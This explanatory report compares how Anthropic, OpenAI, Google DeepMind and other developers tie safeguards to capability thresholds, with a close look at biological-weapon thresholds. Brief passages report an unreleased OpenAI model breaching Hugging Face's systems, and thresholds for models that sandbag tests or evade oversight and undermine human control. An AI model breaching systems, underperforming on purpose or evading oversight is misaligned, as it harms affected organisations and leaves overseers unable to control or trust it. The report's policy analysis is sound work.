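# Safeguards tied to capability thresholds at different AI developers, and the problem of consistency

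## How a capability threshold triggers safeguards

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and reducing the most severe risks of its models, such as help with making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. In most of these frameworks, the developer describes a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and promises to have certain safeguards in place before taking a given step with a model that reaches it. For instance, if a model can coach someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen, a filter that blocks such coaching must be running before the public can use the model.

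The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments". They are appealing partly for economic reasons, since a developer can put off expensive protections until a model needs them. The developer still decides what will count as needing them before a finished product is waiting to ship.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body of large developers, describes two judgements that the rule usually involves in practice. The developer first tests what the model can do without safeguards. If the result crosses the capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is low enough to go ahead. If it is, the model can be released, even in the same week that it crossed the threshold.

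### The kinds of safeguard

Access controls limit who may use a model or some of its abilities. A developer might, for example, open its model's hacking skills only to security firms whose identity it has checked. Protection of model weights guards the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's knowledge; a simple measure is to require two employees to approve any transfer of the weights. (Developers often grade this protection on a scale from the research organisation RAND, by how capable a thief it must withstand.)

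Deployment restrictions limit whether, where and in what form a developer releases a model. A company may keep a model for its own staff, or offer it through a website without publishing the weights. Monitoring means watching use as it happens. For example, software can scan conversations for signs of weapons work and alert a reviewer. The most drastic measure is a pause, in which the developer stops a training run or shelves a release because it lacks adequate safeguards for what the model can now do.

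Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they combine several of these measures so that one can catch what another misses. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), this is the usual strategy because each measure fails in some cases.

Frameworks differ in which elements they include. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR compared twelve frameworks. All twelve included deployment safeguards, and eleven included protection of model weights. Only nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

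### Where the frameworks came from

METR came up with the idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic was the first to put it into practice, with version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused, that would not have happened without it, and that were on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A week later, METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that a developer should specify what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR thought wide adoption would cut the risk of catastrophe significantly, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented them as a first step that companies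 could take by themselves.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to the UK Government's press release, the signatories also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Seven developers published their first frameworks in February 2025.

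*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change over time, lists twelve developers with a published framework as of September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR had listed the same twelve nine months earlier. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had published no such framework when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhipu, now Z.AI, has since helped write general guidance for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

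### Five points at which two rules can part

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have models with identical weights. Given the right tools, the model can break into a well-defended company network by itself in about one in three attempts. Each company has a safety framework and intends to follow it.

Alder and Birch may differ before anyone runs a test because their frameworks name different risks. Alder's covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, while Birch's covers only biological weapons, so the break-ins trigger no safeguards at Birch. Real frameworks also differ in this way. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

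Even if Birch does name cyberattacks, the two developers can still set their thresholds in different places. A model crosses Alder's threshold when it can complete an attack on a well-defended network without human help, but it crosses Birch's only when it adds severe damage to what attackers would have caused anyway. Birch's analysts can accept all of Alder's test results and still argue that the model hasn't crossed Birch's threshold, because few criminals would use the ability or because defenders would recover quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found this same difference between the cyber thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025, and concluded that the same ability could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's.

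Developers that share a threshold must still decide what evidence shows that a model has crossed it. Alder and Birch could both adopt Alder's wording but test the same model differently. Alder might give it good tools and fifty attempts to break into a simulated network, and see it succeed about seventeen times. Birch might allow only three attempts. If the model succeeds one time in three, the probability that Birch sees no break-in is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

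Outsiders would struggle to notice the difference because companies often rely on internal tests that nobody else can inspect, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Many thresholds also do not specify whether the assumed attacker is a novice or an expert, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), and a test that leaves out experts can understate the danger. The burden of proof also varies. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous will act later on the same results.

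Suppose both companies announce that the model has crossed the threshold. Alder limits the model's hacking abilities to security firms it has vetted. Birch lets everyone use the model but runs a filter that blocks requests resembling an attack. Both have kept their commitments, because their frameworks attach different safeguards to the same threshold.

Finally, exceptions can make the two companies' safeguards differ. Suppose both promised to limit access to vetted users, but Birch reserved the right to drop the limit if a competitor released an equally capable model without one. If a third company does so, Birch drops its restrictions while Alder keeps its own, even though neither model has changed. When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2025, all three had clauses of this general type, with varying conditions on their use.

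### The same rule or the same risk

These are all differences between written policies, and they don't establish whether Birch's model is more dangerous to the public than Alder's. "Consistency" can mean that two developers have the same written rule, with the same risks, threshold, evidence, safeguards and exceptions, or that they leave the same residual risk, and neither guarantees the other.

The arithmetic of expected harm makes this concrete. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from a given type of attack as

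E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The model's own contribution is the total with the model minus the total without it. Safeguards can work on N or on P.

Suppose that, without safeguards, the model would lead to 1,000 attacks a year that nobody would otherwise attempt, that 20% of them would succeed, and that each success would cause $1 million in harm. The added harm would be $200 million a year. Alder's vetting turns away nine attackers in ten, which leaves 100 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million in harm. Birch's filter leaves all 1,000 attempts but cuts the success rate to 2%, which also results in 20 successes and $20 million in harm. The two safeguards work differently but provide the same protection.

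Identical safeguards can also give unequal protection. Suppose both companies install the same filter, which stops nine malicious requests out of ten, but Alder closes an account after the first blocked request and Birch lets the user try again. Neither framework mentions what happens after a blocked request. An attacker with one try at Alder gets through 10% of the time. With ten tries at Birch, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if each try is independent of the last, and a real attacker who learns from failure should do better. Repeated tries also matter in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards.

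The form of release can matter more than any of this. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for public access through the developer's own service. The factor is below 1 for vetted access and can rise above 1 for open weights, since users can copy the model and remove its protections. These values are so far illustrative guesses, but it is hard to dispute that vetting reduces exposure and open weights can increase it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance that Z.AI helped to write, concludes that developers of open-weight models should set their capability triggers lower, which implies that developers sometimes need different written rules to reach the same residual risk.

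Developers' safeguards are hard to compare by the risk that remains, because nobody can yet measure residual risk well. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Outsiders therefore rely on the written rules, which are public but often too vague to support a comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks and found a median score of 18%, with commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would decide. Several developers have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

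Developers also keep revising these texts. Zhu traced 306 substantive changes to existing commitments across successive versions. Three quarters of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where developers published an account of their revisions, readers could not fully identify 64% of the substantive changes, including additions, from that account alone. Weaker wording takes away a promise that anyone could have used to check the protection. It does not prove that the protection itself is weaker, for the same reason that Birch's filter could match Alder's vetting.

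The consistency problem is that equally capable models may pose unequal risks to the public depending on who built them, and the published rules don't reliably show whether they do. Weaker safeguards at one company can harm people other than its customers. An attacker whom Alder turns away can take the same request to Birch, and if Birch allows it, Alder's vetting has only changed which company's model the attacker used.

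## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require when a threshold is crossed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make different promises about a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI promises not to release the model until its safeguards are good enough. At its higher threshold, OpenAI also promises not to develop the model further without such safeguards. Google DeepMind makes a similar promise about release but not about training. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, it has promised mainly to maintain its existing protections and publish its reasoning about the risks, and it commits to delaying a model only in narrow circumstances.

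### Anthropic: from lists of controls to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. If a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for instance, it moved up a level and needed stricter controls. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models that were still several generations away, and that the company had hoped to add the missing details as it learned more.

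In version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic stopped prescribing the technical measures that made up ASL-3 and instead described the standard they had to meet. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from a threshold, rather than rely on tests fixed in advance to show whether it had crossed one. The threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help became a "checkpoint", so reaching it would prompt more testing instead of automatically bringing in stricter safeguards. According to the changelog at the back of the policy, Anthropic kept its central promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

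In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It found the costs reasonable. (In version 2.2, published the same month, it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, on the grounds that they made little difference to the risks in question.)

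The levels above ASL-3 were a bigger problem, partly because, according to Anthropic, nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results of such studies remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. In cases like this the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

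The safeguards for the higher levels were also becoming too demanding for one company to meet alone. RAND's top security level, SL5, means protection against the most capable state attackers, and RAND called it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine their purpose and rewrote the policy instead.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold. The company plans to adopt the first set regardless of what its competitors do. It thinks the whole industry should adopt the second, but says it cannot commit to that alone. The policy has four thresholds: helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, helping well-resourced teams make new ones, being in a position to carry out sabotage inside an important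 organisation, and automating research. Cyberattacks have no separate threshold.

Anthropic's plans for itself nearly match its recommendations to other developers on known weapons, but the two are far apart on automated research. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, including the filters that block dangerous conversations, at least as strong as they are now, and it expects them to meet the standard it recommends. For automated research, it recommends that a developer show that nobody, including teams backed by a top-tier state and the developer's own chief executive, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This would probably require security around RAND's SL4. Anthropic could carry out its own plan in full and still fall well short of this recommendation. It plans to try some ambitious security research, log all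 its critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour, get better at finding holes in its own filters, and publish the results.

Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations say that at each threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. The policy lists only the measures that such an argument would probably need. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for models that don't exist yet, but acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. To address this, it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all the relevant developers, ideally under rules that countries have harmonised.

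For now, though, Anthropic judges its own arguments. Every three to six months, rather than with each new model, it publishes a Risk Report covering the evidence on each danger, the risk remaining after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones.

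Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the analysis is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge it. These reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the policy doesn't give them a veto.

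If safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a model past the automated-research threshold, and both depend on how advanced its competitors are or how well they protect their own models. In any other case, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. The limits on this commitment matter most for automated research, where much of the protection still has to be invented, and least for known biological weapons, where the protections already exist and the company has promised to keep them.

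How Anthropic defines automated research therefore matters a great deal. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress fit into one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Two years at that rate give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress would have doubled in speed if developers achieved that in one year.

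This leaves a gap that Anthropic made explicit in version 3.4. AI could speed up research dramatically without meeting the second condition if something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed progress by the same amount. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating uncontrollably. It has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

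### OpenAI: two thresholds with two deadlines

OpenAI ties its safeguards more directly to particular stages of a model's life cycle. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI chose dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

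OpenAI is still studying five other abilities that didn't meet these criteria, including deliberately underperforming on tests and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. It deals with persuasion in separate policies. Google DeepMind has thresholds that cover manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons, so a model that helped someone build a radiological weapon could cross a threshold at Google DeepMind without crossing one at OpenAI.

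Each of OpenAI's three areas has two thresholds. A model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. If OpenAI discovers halfway through training that a model is High in biology, it can keep training while it builds filters, as long as they work by the launch. If the model is Critical, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards immediately, and on a literal reading of the rule it can't continue until it has them.

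At both thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The announcement doesn't define this phrase numerically, and its meaning depends on a review process. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on how the safeguards work and how the company has checked them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, reads both reports and assesses the remaining risk. It can recommend approving the release, doing more tests or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice, while a board committee oversees the process.

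The stricter rule for Critical models first applied on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

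This shows that OpenAI is willing to interrupt training for safety reasons. It's weaker evidence that the threshold caused the interruption, because OpenAI also cites the Hugging Face breach, which might well have been reason enough without any framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the first the company had rated at that level.

OpenAI also announced in August that it would expand the Preparedness Framework itself, aiming to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. The new version doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, it was still applying the April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues,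 and that the company was still working on a framework to codify this.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI therefore seems to follow stricter rules than the ones in its published framework, but outsiders have to piece them together from blog posts. (Its Frontier Governance Framework is something else. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.)

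### Google DeepMind: critical and tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in its fourth version, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The current levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research.

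Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. Because a later version could cross a level between assessments, Google also sets an "alert threshold" a little below each level. If a model reaches this threshold, the company must investigate and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually involve new safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

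Once a model reaches a critical level, Google develops and tests safeguards and assesses the residual risk. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" for its training rules in September 2026. Anthropic's "strong argument" is a similar idea. All three companies now put more weight on the quality of an argument than on a list of controls. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but outsiders can check whether a company has installed a filter far more easily than they can judge whether its case for the filter is convincing.

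To decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. For misuse risks, it can also consider which models are already available elsewhere and how well protected they are. Google describes the process as partly subjective and aims for proportionate safeguards, "balancing safety with innovation".

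Google must have safeguards against misuse ready before it releases a model externally, but not before internal use or further development. For the levels that concern AI research, it must also have safeguards before certain risky internal uses, such as letting the model automate research or build the company's own security systems, but not before further training. Protection of the model weights is the only requirement that also applies to further development. Google recommends a security level for each critical level, and can either meet it or judge that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. For small, private releases, Google may let a few trusted testers use a model without a full assessment if its internal reviewers consider the remaining risk acceptable.

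The April 2026 revision added a lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) noted the change in an update to its earlier announcement of version 3.0. There are two Tracked Capability Levels so far, one of which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the other when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

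This wording places the burden of proof differently from that of the critical levels, which a model reaches when it "provides" enough help to attackers, or "has been used" to accelerate research. If Google's tests were inconclusive, a model could therefore count as having reached the tracked level for loss of control but might remain below the critical level for cyberattacks, which have no tracked level. Reaching a tracked level also has lighter consequences. Google assesses the residual risk but doesn't have to write a safety case, and it recommends no specific security level.

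The framework is least specific about who decides. Google leaves each decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying whether that is, for example, a committee of safety researchers or a group of product executives. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the revision as an improvement overall, but its new governance section as thin and external accountability as limited. Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

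### The same crossing under three rules

The table compares the three frameworks as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a crossing obliges** | Carry out the company's own plan and publish a risk analysis | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Safeguards, a residual risk assessment and a safety case |
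| **When safeguards are due** | No general deadline; existing biological protections stay in place | High: before deployment. Critical: during development too | Before external release; for AI research, also before risky internal use |
| **How the company judges them** | Remaining risk weighed against benefits in a Risk Report | Safeguards Report and review of residual risk | Whether residual risk is "acceptable" |
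| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed "governance function" |
| **If safeguards aren't ready** | Delay in two cases that depend on competitors; otherwise consider a pause | Release waits; for Critical models, development waits too | Release waits; training can continue |

How much these differences matter depends on the danger. Suppose each company is about to release a model that can coach a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen, and a week before the launch, testers find a trick that reliably defeats the filter. OpenAI would have to wait until its leadership was satisfied with a repair. Google DeepMind would also have to postpone the public launch, although it might still give the model to a few trusted testers. Anthropic's policy does not forbid the launch outright, but launching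 with a broken filter would contradict its plan to keep its protections at least as robust as before, and it would have to report the lapse. All three would probably delay, so the differences in wording would matter little to the public in this case.

Now suppose that the model can automate AI research, and that the companies intend to use it only to build its successor, without releasing it. If OpenAI rates the model as Critical, it needs sufficient safeguards before developing the model further. Google DeepMind can continue to train the model but needs sufficient safeguards before using it for research. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of the risk within 30 days. It would have to delay only if it was clearly in the lead or if all its relevant competitors could show that they had strong safety measures. The three rules could therefore lead to three different outcomes, and the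 public would have little chance to notice because the model would not be released.

The companies might not agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's definition covers models that replace its research staff at up to about five times the cost, while Google's highest research level requires "approximately comparable" costs. An AI workforce that did all the human researchers' work at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's definition but arguably not Google's. The gap would close as AI systems became cheaper, but until then Google could treat a model as one level less dangerous than Anthropic would.

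### Twelve frameworks

Beyond these three companies, the differences are more basic. METR's counts showed that some of the twelve frameworks have no capability thresholds, and only eight include conditions for halting development. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a firm promise to stop counts the same as a hedged one. It also used versions that two of the companies have since replaced, Anthropic's 2.2 and Google DeepMind's 3.0. Anthropic's older version had a general commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but its current one has only the two narrow commitments to delay. The figure of eight is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of how many developers would actually stop training today.

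G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has taken an approach close to the one that Anthropic abandoned. Its framework has a table that matches each capability threshold to a level of safeguards. Once G42 announces that a model has crossed a threshold, anyone, including a rival or a regulator, can look up the required safeguards and ask whether the company has put them in place. Under Anthropic's current policy, they would have to read a Risk Report and judge whether its argument was strong.

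G42's approach also has drawbacks. A table written before the model exists may specify the wrong measures, as Anthropic found with its own lists. It can also seem more precise than it is, because the company still decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. A developer that dislikes the required safeguards can dispute the test results that would trigger them. Google DeepMind's framework is in between. It pairs each critical level with a recommended level of security, but Google can depart from the recommendation if it considers other protection adequate.

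*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, gives each framework a percentage score based on dozens of criteria drawn from risk management principles in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The median score was 18%, the lowest was below 10% and the highest was about 35%.

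These scores are low, but that could be because the standard is unrealistic. To see how much of the standard at least one developer already meets, the researchers also calculated the score of a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 60% on identifying risks and 0% on governance, while another scored 0% and 40%. Their averages would be 30% and 20%. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 60% and 40%, for an average of 50%.

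Across the real frameworks, this composite reached 51% in the March 2026 version of the study. The typical developer could thus nearly triple its score without inventing anything, simply by adopting what some competitor has already put in writing. But nearly half of the available marks would still be out of reach, because no developer had a practice that earned them. If all twelve companies agreed on the best rules that any of them has today, they would be much more consistent and would still fall far short of what the researchers consider good risk management. (Sceptics can reasonably question whether methods from older industries suit AI, where nobody has decades of accident statistics to work with. That would be a reason to doubt the exact percentages more than the ranking.)

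Grading a company's framework also reveals little about how the company behaves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had been in force for over a year when an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026. OpenAI later disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Someone grading the framework would probably not have found this gap, because it was in how the company ran its computers.

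Companies can also do more than they have promised. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short in alignment tests. Misalignment isn't among the three areas for which OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds. A scorer would rightly have given OpenAI no credit for holding the model back, because without a written rule the company could make the opposite choice next time and break no promise. Finding out whether the rules lead to different protection requires following particular models to see when each company recognised a dangerous ability, which safeguards it switched on in response, and what attackers could still get through.

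## Help with biological weapons: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are most alike on biological weapons. Each company has a threshold for models that would help people with modest skills or resources cause mass harm. Yet in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 without knowing whether those models had crossed their respective thresholds, while Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed its own.

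### Who counts as a novice, and compared with what

Anthropic's threshold is about people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science. OpenAI's High threshold is about "novice" actors, by which it means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind's threshold, in the framework it published two months before Gemini 3 Pro, is about "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues think this implies a similar level of expertise, but it doesn't have to, because an experienced virologist could be working alone with little money.

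The companies also differ on what the model must help someone do. Anthropic's threshold covers helping people make or obtain a weapon and then use it. OpenAI's framework mentions only creating a known threat, although OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the threshold as also covering deployment. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model that could coach a graduate through production but not help after that could cross OpenAI's threshold, as worded in the framework, without crossing the other two.

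According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also had thresholds for models that give significant help to people with limited scientific expertise. But the companies called this help "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of these words has an agreed meaning. They also disagree on who counts as a novice. Microsoft gives a science education as an example of medium skill, while OpenAI would call someone with that education a novice. Amazon and Meta also ask whether people could carry out the work reliably or consistently, which is harder to show than whether a model helped them.

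The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable. It could be 0.01% or all of them. If 100,000 novices tried, ten would succeed in the first case and all 100,000 in the second.

Each developer must also decide what to compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline and assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year to spend. Amazon and Meta used the other tools available at the time. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "reference scenarios" without specifying a year.

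The choice of baseline can matter more than the wording. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 4% with the online resources of 2023, and 9% with the other AI models now available. A new model raises the chance to 10%. That is five times the 2021 figure and 2.5 times the 2023 figure, but hardly more than the figure for the other models. A developer that compares its model with those already available could reasonably call the uplift insignificant, and so could the next developer to release a slightly better model, even as the absolute danger keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum recognises this problem but worries that a fixed year will become too inflexible, so it leaves the choice of baseline open.

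### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need stricter safeguards, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore decided to put stricter safeguards on its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, before it knew how capable the model would be and whether or not they turned out to be necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to need practice in running them.

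Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it in May 2025 under the ASL-3 protections while still working out whether the model needed them. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests cleared the model.

Anthropic's policy at the time required staff to show that a model was still far enough below a threshold, so uncertainty was enough to justify the stricter safeguards.

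OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs, which became its first release classified as High in biology. In August it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification as a precaution, saying it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

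All the models OpenAI tested, including GPT-5, scored above the median expert on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, but below the median scientist on a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that GPT-5 was about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without the High classification. Judging by these tests, OpenAI had become more cautious in the four months between the two releases, while its models had not become much more dangerous.

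SecureBio also tested xAI's Grok 4, which scored within four percentage points of GPT-5 on three of four biology tests and about ten points lower on the fourth. These scores can't establish whether either model crossed a threshold, but on this evidence xAI had nearly as much reason to take precautions as OpenAI did.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as not having reached the company's threshold. This assessment may well have been correct. The three companies didn't run the same tests, so their decisions can't show that the three models were equally dangerous.

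Google DeepMind's threshold would also have been hard to cross on the available evidence. It applies to a model that "provides" enough uplift to add severe harm, and a high score on a biology test doesn't prove that. If the results are inconclusive, a company that has to show its model is safely below the threshold will add safeguards, and one that has to show its model is above the threshold won't. (Google DeepMind doesn't always wait for proof, since it too took precautions with new models in 2025.)

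### Why the tests don't settle it

Most of the evidence is about models' knowledge. An attacker would also need to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the agent, and Anterola and colleagues found that tests cover these later stages poorly. They treat the chance of a successful attack as the product of the chances of completing each stage.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly, a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of releasing the weapon effectively. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A model that makes the planning perfect doubles this to 0.2%, the most that better planning alone can achieve. A second model that also makes the attacker five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory raises the overall chance to 1%, but both models would get full marks on a test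 of planning knowledge.

There is little direct evidence from people using models. In a controlled exercise that RAND published in 2024, teams with access to a language model did not produce attack plans that were significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering the whole process. Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

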